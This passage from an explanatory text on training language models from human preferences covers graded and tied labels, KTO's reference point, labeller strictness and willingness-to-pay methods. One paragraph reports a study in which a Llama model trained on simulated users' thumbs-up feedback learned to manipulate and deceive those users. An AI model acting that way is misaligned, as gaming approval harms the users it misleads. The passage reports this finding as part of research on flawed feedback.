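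Picking the best of 500 finished responses depends only on their order, so we can't tell from this test whether the gaps between scores matter elsewhere. In RLHF, they do. If we change the scores of A, B and C from 3.30, 2.20 and 0 to 1.10, 0.69 and 0, the order stays the same, but the best model for β = 1 now gives A 20% of the time and B and C 40% each, instead of 45% each for A and B and 10% for C.

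Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the gaps between values also matter when the outcome is uncertain. In the doctor's choice between a risky treatment and a safe one, a reward model that ranks the outcomes correctly but gets the gaps wrong could score either treatment higher.

### Ties and degrees of preference

Developers often ask labellers how strongly they prefer one response to another. According to Lambert, labellers for an early version of Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while Arena-style scales run from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". But almost everyone reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that labellers for Llama 3 could rate a response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than another.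 The developers treated the top two grades as the same and discarded comparisons with the other two.

Liu and colleagues keep all the labels by giving each one a number between 0 and 1. "Better" is 1, "slightly better" is 0.75, a tie is 0.5, "slightly worse" is 0.25 and "worse" is 0. The loss for a pair with label Z and score gap d is

Loss = −Z × ln σ(d) − (1 − Z) × ln σ(−d)

A single "slightly better" label gives exactly the same loss as the 100 labellers who split 75 to 25 over answers A and B, so training moves the gap between the two rewards towards 1.10. A tie moves it towards 0. With two-way labels, a single labeller might be one of the 25, and the reward model could overfit to that choice. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce this kind of overfitting, as long as the labels are right on average.

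A "slightly better" label is right on average only if 75% of people would prefer the response, and one proposal is to write this definition into the labellers' instructions. The words don't usually mean this. Removing a typo makes an answer only slightly better, but nearly everyone would prefer the result, so the correct label is 1 rather than 0.75. The instruction also asks labellers to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

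This difficulty did not arise in the experiments because a large reward model supplied the labels. Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models on labels with different numbers of levels, then tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons not used in training.

| Labels | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
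| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie. On comparisons similar to the training data, accuracy was between 93% and 94% for every type of label. These results are good evidence that finer labels help when they are right on average, but they don't show that people can provide such labels.

A second experiment kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 and changed the share of ties. Replacing a quarter, half or three quarters of the clear choices with ties always improved accuracy on similar data, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. On RewardBench, results improved in three cases and worsened in three. When every label was a tie, the reward models learned to give all responses nearly the same score, which fits the labels perfectly but makes the models useless for telling better responses from worse ones.

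A label of 0.5 also treats every tie as a sign of equal value. If labellers choose "tie" because they can't weigh a thorough answer against a kind one, training still pulls the two scores together.

### Learning what the labels mean

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats each label as a range of perceived gaps between two responses, rather than as a fixed number. The method assumes that a labeller perceives the gap with some random noise, then picks the label whose range contains it. Training learns the thresholds between the ranges together with the scores. (The website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, shows this paper's abstract under the title of an unrelated paper, *I Can't Believe It Can't Count*.)

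Suppose the labels run from −3, "significantly worse", to +3, "significantly better", and the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on each side of zero. A perceived gap between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a +1, and so on. If the true gap is 1.10 and the noise is logistic, the chances of each label are:

| −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
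| 2% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 24% | 27% | 13% |

This is Luce's idea of a just noticeable difference with several thresholds and some noise. With only one threshold on each side, it is the same as an older extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Liu and colleagues had rejected that extension as needlessly complicated, partly because developers would have to set the threshold by hand.

Earlier methods for graded labels also relied on numbers that developers chose. Some required a minimum gap for each label, with a larger gap for "significantly better" than for "better". Others gave strong preferences more weight in the loss, or used fractions as Liu and colleagues do. *Beyond Binary Preferences* fixes only the order of the labels in advance, which suits an ordinal scale better. But its method still assumes that noise is logistic and that "slightly better" covers the same range of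 gaps for every labeller and prompt.

The researchers penalize large thresholds to keep the scores and thresholds from growing without limit. Without the penalty, if the scores and thresholds already explained every label, doubling all of them would make the fit look even better. The size of the scores therefore depends partly on how strong a penalty the researchers choose.

They trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on two datasets in which people had graded pairs of responses from −3 to +3. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and a similar test, RM-Bench, so there were 12 comparisons with the older methods. The best version, which used thresholds symmetrical around zero, had an average accuracy of 71.1% over the 12, against 69.4% for weighting the loss, 69.1% for minimum gaps and 66.8% for fractions. In five of the 12, at least one older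 method did better. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so some of these differences may be chance.

The gain is clearer when the task is to predict the label itself. On 448 new pairs, the method predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers added thresholds to the older reward models after training, the best results were 16.1% for exact labels and 48.7% within one level. The method also made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When it made an error, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the Bradley-Terry model. Part of this difference in error size may come from the penalty, which keeps all the scores small, including the correct ones.

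In another test, the researchers moved the labels by one level, and accuracy hardly changed, as we would expect if the thresholds can adjust to labellers who are consistently too generous or too harsh. Random labels did more damage, but the reward model did as well as before when a quarter of the labels were random, and it still learned something useful when half were. The researchers describe how to use the same thresholds in DPO but haven't tested this.

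In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen et al. (2026) use a reward model that gives a probability for each level of quality instead of one score. They report that this improved accuracy by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2026) train language models on rankings of several responses and found that this consistently beat the methods they compared it with.

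### Comparisons beside other rewards

For many tasks, a program can replace human judgement by checking, for example, whether code passes its tests or whether a mathematics answer is right. Developers can use the result directly as a reward. Reports from 2026 on NVIDIA's Nemotron models show how developers now combine such checks with comparisons.

In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning uses automatically checked rewards, and RLHF comes at the end to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of checked rewards that also covers chat and safety. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) runs both kinds of training together and scores each response with either an automatic check or a reward model, depending on the task.

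A model can make the comparisons during training instead of people. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a large language model compared every pair of responses that the new model wrote to a prompt. The developers had trained this judge on HelpSteer3, one of the two datasets of human grades in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Developers still use DPO too, but the preferences can come from an automatic check. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the developers labelled answers as good or bad according to whether they were correct, then trained on these labels with DPO and a second method that classifies single answers.

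For open-ended tasks, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Focal Reward* (2026) says that such judges are now common because they give more structured feedback than one overall preference. The rubric score in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, is a weighted average:

Rubric score = Σ (weight × score on the criterion) / Σ weights

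A report that meets two criteria with weights of 3 and 1 but fails a third with a weight of 1 scores 4/5 = 0.8. This rubric score makes up 50% of the total reward, format and citations make up 20% each, and use of search makes up 10%. These weights don't depend on how often people chose one report over another. Someone has to decide directly how much each criterion counts, which is the kind of judgement that comparisons let people avoid.

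All five Nemotron reports come from one company that publishes its methods. Lambert notes that most industrial RLHF is closed, so outsiders can't check how much other leading developers rely on comparisons, or whether their models reflect the instructions they gave labellers.

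## How does a system learn from labels of good and bad?

Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, and many apps let them give it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. DPO can't use these labels, because its loss needs a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a prompt, one response, and a label that marks the response as desirable or undesirable. Such labels cost less than comparisons, and developers can collect far more of them.

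### From a label to a value

KTO starts from nearly the same implied score as DPO, which it calls the reward:

r = ln(π(response) / π_ref(response))

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. Every reward is 0 before training starts. If training has made a response 7.4 times as likely, its reward is ln 7.4, or about 2. The reward measures how much training has changed the response's probability so far, and the label determines whether training should raise or lower that probability.

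KTO compares the reward with a reference point, z₀, and turns the difference into a value:

- Desirable response: v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))
- Undesirable response: v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, β sets the slope, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for the two labels. Training minimises the average of λ − v, which means raising the values.

Suppose a desirable response has a reward of 2, and the slope and weight are both 1. If the reference point is 0.5, the response's value is σ(1.5), about 0.82. If the reference point is 2.5, its value is σ(−0.5), about 0.38. The same reward is a gain in the first case and a loss in the second, like Norcross's half of the estate.

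Kahneman and Tversky's value curve made training numerically unstable, so KTO uses the logistic function instead. It keeps the S-shape, which is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. Kahneman and Tversky's curve came from experiments with money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues think people's reactions to text almost certainly follow a different one.

The two weights take the place of loss aversion, but they depend on the label rather than on whether the reward is above or below the reference point. Both are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. In practice they mainly compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making λ_D times the number of desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times as large as λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_D would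 be 10 to 15 if λ_U is 1. When avoiding bad outputs matters most, as with toxic text, they suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight.

### Where the reference point comes from

KTO calculates its reference point from the model in training. This reference point is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that RLHF penalises, and equals the average reward of the responses the model would currently give.

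In the previous section's example of three answers about medicines, training with β = 1 moved the probabilities from 10%, 30% and 60% to 45%, 45% and 10%, so the rewards are 1.50, 0.41 and −1.79. The reference point is the average reward weighted by the new probabilities, which is 0.68. Answer B's reward is below this even though training made the answer more likely. If a model raises the rewards of many responses at once, the reference point also rises, so the model makes little progress.

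Calculating the average exactly would require generating many new responses at every step. KTO instead takes a small batch of examples, pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and averages the rewards of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it uses 0. The result is the reference point for every example in the batch, so a poem and a medical answer can have the same one. Ethayarajh and colleagues admit that this estimate is biased, but argue that people's reference points are too, because people give too much weight to outputs they have judged recently.

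Training treats the reference point as a constant, so its effect is easy to work out. Each label pushes the log-probability of its response up or down with a force of

λ × β × σ(β(r − z₀)) × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

Moving the reference point changes the size of the force KTO applies, but never its direction. In the example with a reward of 2, the force is 0.15 when the reference point is 0.5 and 0.24 when it is 2.5. It is upwards both times because the response is desirable.

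Later methods calculate the reference point differently. *ToolRec* (2026), which trains on-device assistants to suggest queries, describes the reference point as an average over the whole dataset. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses the average reward of the examples in the batch, because exact probabilities are too hard to compute for diffusion language models. The trained model's adjusted win rates against the original, as scored by an automatic judge, were 65.9% on one dataset and 62.3% on another.

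A reference point set by the batch average depends on the mix of labels. If desirable examples have rewards of 2 and undesirable ones −2, a batch of two desirable examples and one undesirable gives a reference point of 0.67, while a batch of one desirable and two undesirable gives −0.67. The main alternative to KTO, BCO (*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2024), puts the reference point between the rewards of the two groups. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), Ma, Zhao and colleagues warn that BCO's estimate can still drift when undesirable examples dominate a batch. They keep a separate running average for each group and use the midpoint, which would be 0 for both batches above.

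*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) changes the reference model itself. Ordinary KTO trains on a fixed set of responses. An "online" version keeps generating and scoring new ones, which usually works better but takes longer. For Llama 3 8B, KTO on a fixed set matched the online version when the researchers limited extreme probability ratios and regularly replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. Most of the improvement came from replacing the reference model. The paper argues that the standard for judging a model changes as the model changes. But a language model judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people's standards change in this way.

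### How KTO compared with DPO

The original experiments used Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion. Ethayarajh and colleagues combined three public sets of comparisons for training, and labelled every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with answers from the datasets.

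After initial training on example answers, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size. Without that training, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, on a dataset called UltraFeedback, and tried removing parts of KTO. The last column averages six tests, including the three shown.

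| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Questions in many languages (TydiQA) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| KTO with a reference point of 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 38.1 |
| KTO with a curve that flattens only for gains | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 36.4 |

Fixing the reference point at 0 lowered scores by an average of 1.8 points, while changing the S-shaped curve lowered them by 3.5 and removed nearly all of KTO's lead. The S-shape therefore seems to have mattered more than the moving reference point.

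KTO also worked with few desirable examples. For Llama 7B, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses, kept all the undesirable ones and raised λ_D to 13.33. The model still beat one trained with DPO on the full data. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data for Mistral 7B by 72%. KTO's win rate on this smaller dataset was 63.1%, against 60.0% for DPO with all the comparisons.

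*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared the methods again on Qwen 2.5 models, using the same code and data for each. On GSM8K, KTO was 2.1 points ahead of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but 3.6 points behind at 7 billion. Li also tested 19 alternatives to DPO at the 1.5-billion size, including KTO, and none was significantly better than DPO. Li found no gain close to the earlier 13.5 points on GSM8K, but trained on mathematics problems rather than UltraFeedback. KTO does not reliably beat DPO when comparisons are available, so its main advantage is that it can use single labels.

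### What comparisons leave open

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that comparisons can't determine prospect-theoretic values. Suppose two answers to a prompt have rewards of 2 and 0.9. With a slope of 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 75% of people will prefer the first. Subtracting 2 from both rewards changes neither this prediction nor the best model for RLHF. But if a person's reference point is fixed at 0.5, the subtraction lowers the answers' prospect-theoretic values from 0.82 and 0.60 to 0.38 and 0.17, which changes both answers from gains to losses.

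A label can supply the zero that comparisons lack. But the theorem assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards shift, so it doesn't show that KTO finds the right zero. KTO defines its reference point as an average of rewards, so subtracting 2 from every reward would also lower the reference point by 2.

The researchers suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. People preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's in 72.9% of cases and DPO's in 62.1%, while GPT-4 preferred them in 65.2% and 60.0%. But the "desirable" labels in training came from comparisons, so they meant only "better than the other answer" and contained no extra information about anyone's standard.

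### Noise and contradictions

Some labels are mistakes, and these can end up having little effect on training with KTO because its curve is flat far from the reference point. With a slope of 1, a desirable response whose reward is 6 below the reference point gets only a hundredth of the weight it would get at the reference point. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to comparisons where its implied scores disagree most with the label.

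A correct example can also be far from the reference point because it is hard to learn, and KTO will then ignore necessary training data. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller slope and longer training to reduce this risk. They expect DPO to do better when comparisons contain few errors and contradictions, and KTO when they contain many.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also proves that when people contradict each other, the best model for DPO can favour the minority's answer. Suppose 60% prefer answer A to B, 40% prefer B to A, and the reference model is three times as likely to give B. With β = 1, the best model for DPO multiplies the odds of A by 60/40, or 1.5, so B is still twice as likely. A KTO step that weights good and bad labels equally always makes A more likely relative to B.

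The theorem compares DPO's end point with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO's problem also depends heavily on β. At the usual setting of 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, about 58, and A ends up 19 times as likely as B. If three answers form a cycle like the one in the previous section, each gets equal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels. With equal weights these cancel, so KTO, like the Bradley-Terry model, favours none of the three.

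### When labellers have different standards

A label depends on both the answer and the labeller's threshold for calling it desirable. Suppose two people would both score answer A at 5 out of 10 and answer B at 6. The lenient one calls an answer desirable if it scores at least 4, and the strict one if it scores at least 7. If the lenient person labels only A and the strict person labels only B, KTO will make A more likely and B less likely, although both people would choose B if they compared the two.

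KTO's reference point can't correct this, because it is a statistic computed from the model being trained and affects only the size of each update. The labeller's own standard affects KTO only through the label.

More labels don't necessarily help. If a share p of labellers call a response desirable, the proof about contradictory preferences implies that KTO pushes it up when

λ_D × p > λ_U × (1 − p)

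With equal weights, the majority decides. If 40% of labellers are strict, A and B both get 60% desirable labels and both go up. If 60% are strict, both go down, even though no labeller has changed their ranking.

Weighting the two labels can correct for strictness that all labellers share. If developers give the two labels equal total weight, training makes a response more likely when the share of people who like it exceeds the overall share of desirable labels. For example, when only one label in 11 is desirable, a response that 10% of people like will still become more likely. But the weights are the same for every prompt. If strict doctors label the medical answers and lenient hobbyists label the poems, training will make decent medical answers less likely and mediocre poems more likely.

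Varied standards can even be useful if developers assign labellers at random. Suppose the labellers' cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Then 50% call A desirable and 60% call B desirable, which shows that B is better. The labellers' standards work like the random benchmark in expected utility. KTO uses only part of this information, because its loss keeps falling as the reward of any response above the cut-off rises, whether 60% or 95% of people like it. BCO's loss, like the Bradley-Terry loss, has a definite minimum for each share.

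Two judges can rank responses similarly and still label them differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of harmful responses with people's. The model's ranking agreed with the human consensus (correlation 0.83) about as well as an individual person's did (0.82). But its ratings were at a different level on the scale, so the same cut-off would produce different labels.

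Clear guidelines can give everyone the same standard, but someone has to choose that standard, and the choice can change which group appears to disagree with it most. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied ratings of AI-generated images. Trained raters used guidelines to label each image safe or unsafe, while people from different demographic groups scored harm from 0 to 4. Black raters' scores matched the crowd's collective judgement least well, but they did not stand out this way when compared with the trained raters' labels. Latinx and East Asian raters separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups, but their higher scores were the least reliable sign of greater severity under the guidelines.

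Developers can also check whether each labeller is consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests asking labellers to rate the same item more than once, and treating a difference of more than 30 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. This identifies labellers whose standards change between ratings, but not those who are always strict.

Language models have trouble with single ratings too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate responses one at a time. Some gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to responses that GPT-4 had judged the worse of two. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both the same score in another 42.5%. If developers turned such ratings into labels with a cut-off in the middle of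 the scale, most responses would probably be labelled desirable.

### What a label covers

A label for a whole response can also be too coarse. If a program fails because of one faulty function, KTO makes every function in the program less likely, including the correct ones. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds labels for the individual steps of a mathematical argument. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does the same for code by testing each function separately. On a hard set of programming tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 11.5% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with ordinary KTO.

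The researchers then replaced the tests with a language model's judgements. The model agreed moderately well with the tests but rejected too many functions, and the models trained on its labels did worse. The tests could show that the labeller was wrong to be so strict, but no such check exists for a poem or a piece of advice.

Even an accurate label can cause problems if it compares against the wrong baseline. Ma and colleagues train a model to write like a particular user by marking that user's texts as desirable and other people's as undesirable. "Undesirable" here only means "written by someone else", so ordinary training would also suppress good habits that everyone shares. Their method subtracts an estimate of this overlap and did better than standard methods on five writing tasks.

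A thumbs-up shows that the user was pleased, but the answer may still have been bad for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers repeatedly trained a Llama model with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users, and the model learned to manipulate those users. The researchers attribute this to the imperfect feedback rather than to KTO, and expect other training methods to have the same problem.

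## Why can rankings fail to show which system is better overall?

DPO learns from two answers to the same prompt, and KTO learns from one. But a developer has to choose between whole models, and a model that does better on some prompts often does worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate the problem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two models and three prompts.

| What the better answer improves | Better model | How much better |
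| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids a dangerous medical error | A | 100 |
| Small improvement in spelling or style | B | 0.2 |
| Small improvement in spelling or style | B | 0.2 |

Model B wins two of the three prompts, so it has the higher win rate. But model A is better overall, by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6. B would need 500 of its small wins to make up for the one medical error. A developer who sees only which model won each prompt can't work this out, because the rankings don't show the size of each win.

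### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can solve this problem in general. Suppose a hospital and a publisher are each choosing between two models that differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better medical answer, and model B writes the better story. Both agree on which response is better for each prompt, but the hospital prefers A overall because it cares more about the medical answer, while the publisher prefers B because it cares more about the story.

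If we ask the hospital and the publisher to compare the responses prompt by prompt, they give identical answers, however many comparisons they make. An algorithm that uses only those answers must pick the same model for both, so it picks the wrong one for the hospital or the publisher. Therefore, no algorithm can use comparisons of this kind to find the best available model for every possible set of preferences. This applies to RLHF, DPO and any future method that uses the same data.

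Whitfill and Slocum consider a single developer's preferences, and their proof would still hold if one person labelled everything, so the problem doesn't come from disagreement between people.

The developer is in much the same position as the doctor choosing between a risky treatment and a safe one. Nobody knows which prompt will come next, so a model is like a treatment that turns out well in some states of the world and badly in others. Whitfill and Slocum use this parallel to show that if preferences between models meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a model's overall value is the sum of its expected rewards on all the prompts. We can multiply every reward by the same positive number, or add a different constant for each prompt, without changing which models are better. So the developer needs a common unit for medical answers and stories, but not a common zero.

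Rankings would be enough if there were no trade-offs. If some available model gave A's medical answer and also wrote B's story, the hospital and the publisher would both choose it. But a model has limited capacity, and RLHF penalises it for moving far from the reference model. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs by tracking 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those may have been mislabelled, in which case a higher loss does no harm, so the true share of trade-offs could be lower.

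### Nearly unanimous is not the same as important

In the proof, a label shows only which response is better. With the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF also estimates how much better from how often people choose that response. Whitfill and Slocum object that almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as almost everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. If 99% choose the better response in both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same gap, ln 99, or about 4.6. In the three-prompt example, model B would then lead by 9.2 to 4.6.

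The frequencies can also make the serious error look like the smaller one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a nearly even split can mean either that people don't care about a difference or that many didn't notice it. Suppose the dangerous advice sounds so plausible that only 60% of labellers choose the correct answer. The gap is then ln 1.5, about 0.4, less than a tenth of the gap for the spelling mistake. The paper also shows that a Bradley-Terry fit can reverse the true ranking when people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, and that choice frequencies alone can't separate attention from preference.

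### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum borrow a solution from economics. A labeller picks the better of two responses, then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money and put up with the worse response. If the amount is w, training minimises

Loss = (score of the better response − score of the worse response − w)²

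The scores can come from a reward model, as in RLHF, or from the trained model's own probabilities, as in DPO. The DPO version is called cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO).

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between two responses' scores grows, whereas a loss based on willingness to pay is lowest when the gap equals the amount a labeller would pay for the better response. If a labeller would pay $0.20 to remove a typo and $100 to remove a medical error, the target gaps are 0.2 and 100, even if everyone would always choose the better response in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if a reward model learns from accurate payment amounts for every pair of responses to every prompt, maximising its average score always leads to the best available model.

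Five labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgements. Some were undergraduates, and some were freelancers who had labelled text for language models before. The responses came from Chatbot Arena and a public Anthropic dataset. The labellers said that giving an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than just picking a response.

Whitfill and Slocum show two pairs of responses, one drawn at random from those with low payments and one from those with high payments. In the low-payment pair (0.13), both responses explain the term "nuclear family", and the better one is more formal and informative. In the high-payment pair (6.34), the question is about common data structures, and the worse response is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The high payment may therefore reflect a damaged file rather than a bad answer from a model.

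CDPO's predictions of the payments on held-out pairs had a mean squared error 56% smaller than DPO's. The payments therefore contain some predictable information that the choices don't. But only CDPO had trained on payments, so it could have predicted them better even if they measured something other than importance.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model must be wrong because the payments cluster more tightly around the middle, and have thinner tails, than a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the model requires only the noise in each choice to be logistic, and doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary from one pair to another.

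### Do the payments lead to better models?

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge the models as a whole. Labellers compared the responses to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each chose a mixture of the two models, and Whitfill and Slocum counted a mixture as correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred.

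CDPO was correct in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which CDPO was correct in 44 and DPO in 16. These add up to more than 48 because either choice counts as correct when a labeller likes both models equally, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36, CDPO picked the preferred model 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that a person's payments help predict that person's overall choice. But it may overstate the benefit, because someone who has just written down three amounts might simply add them up when asked to choose overall. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which makes a chance finding more likely.

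In a simulation, a reward model replaced the human labellers. CDPO trained on the exact gap between the scores of two responses, while DPO used only which score was higher. Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and CDPO raised the average reward 50% more than DPO did. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000, mostly by getting more of the large gaps right. But the simulated labels had no errors in the amounts, and the final test used the same reward model as the labels. People's payments are much noisier, so the advantage in practice is probably smaller.

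The last experiment trained the same starting model on the real payments.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the response labellers preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
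| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs with large payments and worse on style. We would expect this if labellers pay little for style and the model can't improve on everything at once. But neither method did much better than a coin toss at favouring the preferred response. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, CDPO won about 55% more often than DPO, but it still lost to GPT-4 nearly every time. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for this experiment, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were within half a point of each other.

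The results also depend heavily on β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The table uses β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response 65.0% of the time and DPO 50.0%. With β = 0.25, both fell to 34.0%, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem with the training or the test. CDPO did better than DPO at all three values of β when the results were weighted by payment.

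None of these experiments separates the effect of the payments from that of the new loss. DPO pushes the gap for every pair as wide as it can, while CDPO stops at a target, and this difference alone could change the result. A useful control would train with the squared loss but give every pair the same payment.

### Would people really pay that much?

The labellers never paid anything, which Whitfill and Slocum defend by citing Murphy, Allen and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* as evidence that people state roughly what they would pay. That analysis covers 83 comparisons of stated and actual payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but the mean was 2.6 because a few comparisons had very high ratios, up to 25.

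If everyone overstated every amount by the same factor, the best model would stay the same, because all the rewards would be multiplied by one number. But Murphy and colleagues found that people exaggerate more when the amount is larger. By their estimate, someone who says $10 would pay about $10, while someone who says $32.50 would pay only about $16. An improvement that seems to be worth more than three times as much as another would then be worth only about 1.6 times as much. A bias of this size wouldn't change the verdict on a medical error worth 500 typos, but it could easily change a closer verdict.

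*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found a smaller bias for ordinary products, about 21% on average, which was again larger for more valuable products. Murphy and colleagues found less exaggeration when people chose between options than when they named a price. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found more exaggeration when researchers inferred the price from choices between products than when they asked for it directly, which is how Whitfill and Slocum asked. People also have experience of buying consumer goods, but almost none of buying small improvements to a paragraph.

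Even an honest payment measures value only if each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. Whitfill and Slocum assume this throughout. The assumption is reasonable for small sums but less so for large ones. A student with $50 to spare can't offer $100 to remove a medical error, however much it matters. It is also unclear whose benefit the student should pay for. Someone in good health might pay very little for correct advice about a disease they don't have, while the developer is responsible for what happens to users who do have it.

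For part of the dataset, labellers gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and rated the others relative to it, instead of giving amounts in money. Whitfill and Slocum included both kinds of answer in the final dataset to make it larger.

### Putting five people on one scale

Whitfill and Slocum propose making the labellers comparable by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a positive number makes no difference. But the theorem applies to one set of preferences. With five labellers, the method divides by five different numbers, which changes how much each person's amounts count relative to the others'.

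Suppose a doctor labels medical answers and states payments of $20, $60 and $100, while a hobbyist labels poems and states $1, $3 and $5. Dividing each person's payments by their standard deviation turns both sets into 0.61, 1.84 and 3.06. This removes a distortion if the doctor is just richer, but if the medical improvements really matter 20 times as much, it removes the information the developer was trying to collect.

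Developers can avoid this confusion by assigning prompts to labellers at random, so that everyone sees a similar mix. They would still be judging how to compare people, because dividing by the standard deviation treats someone who hardly cares about any of the differences as if they cared as much as someone who finds many of them serious. Using a single labeller would avoid the problem, but then the model would learn one person's priorities.

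### Are comparisons easier and more reliable?

Developers have mostly avoided asking people for numbers because they expected the numbers to be noisy, hard to give and inconsistent between people. For this worry, Whitfill and Slocum cite, among other works, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes training agents from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour.

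People's comparisons can be more informative than their scores, even though two scores can always be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) explains that a direct comparison can contain less error than two separate scores. Scores would be at least as informative if people compared two items by privately scoring each one and subtracting. In the paper's experiments, comparisons gave more accurate estimates than scores as long as the noise in the comparisons was low enough.

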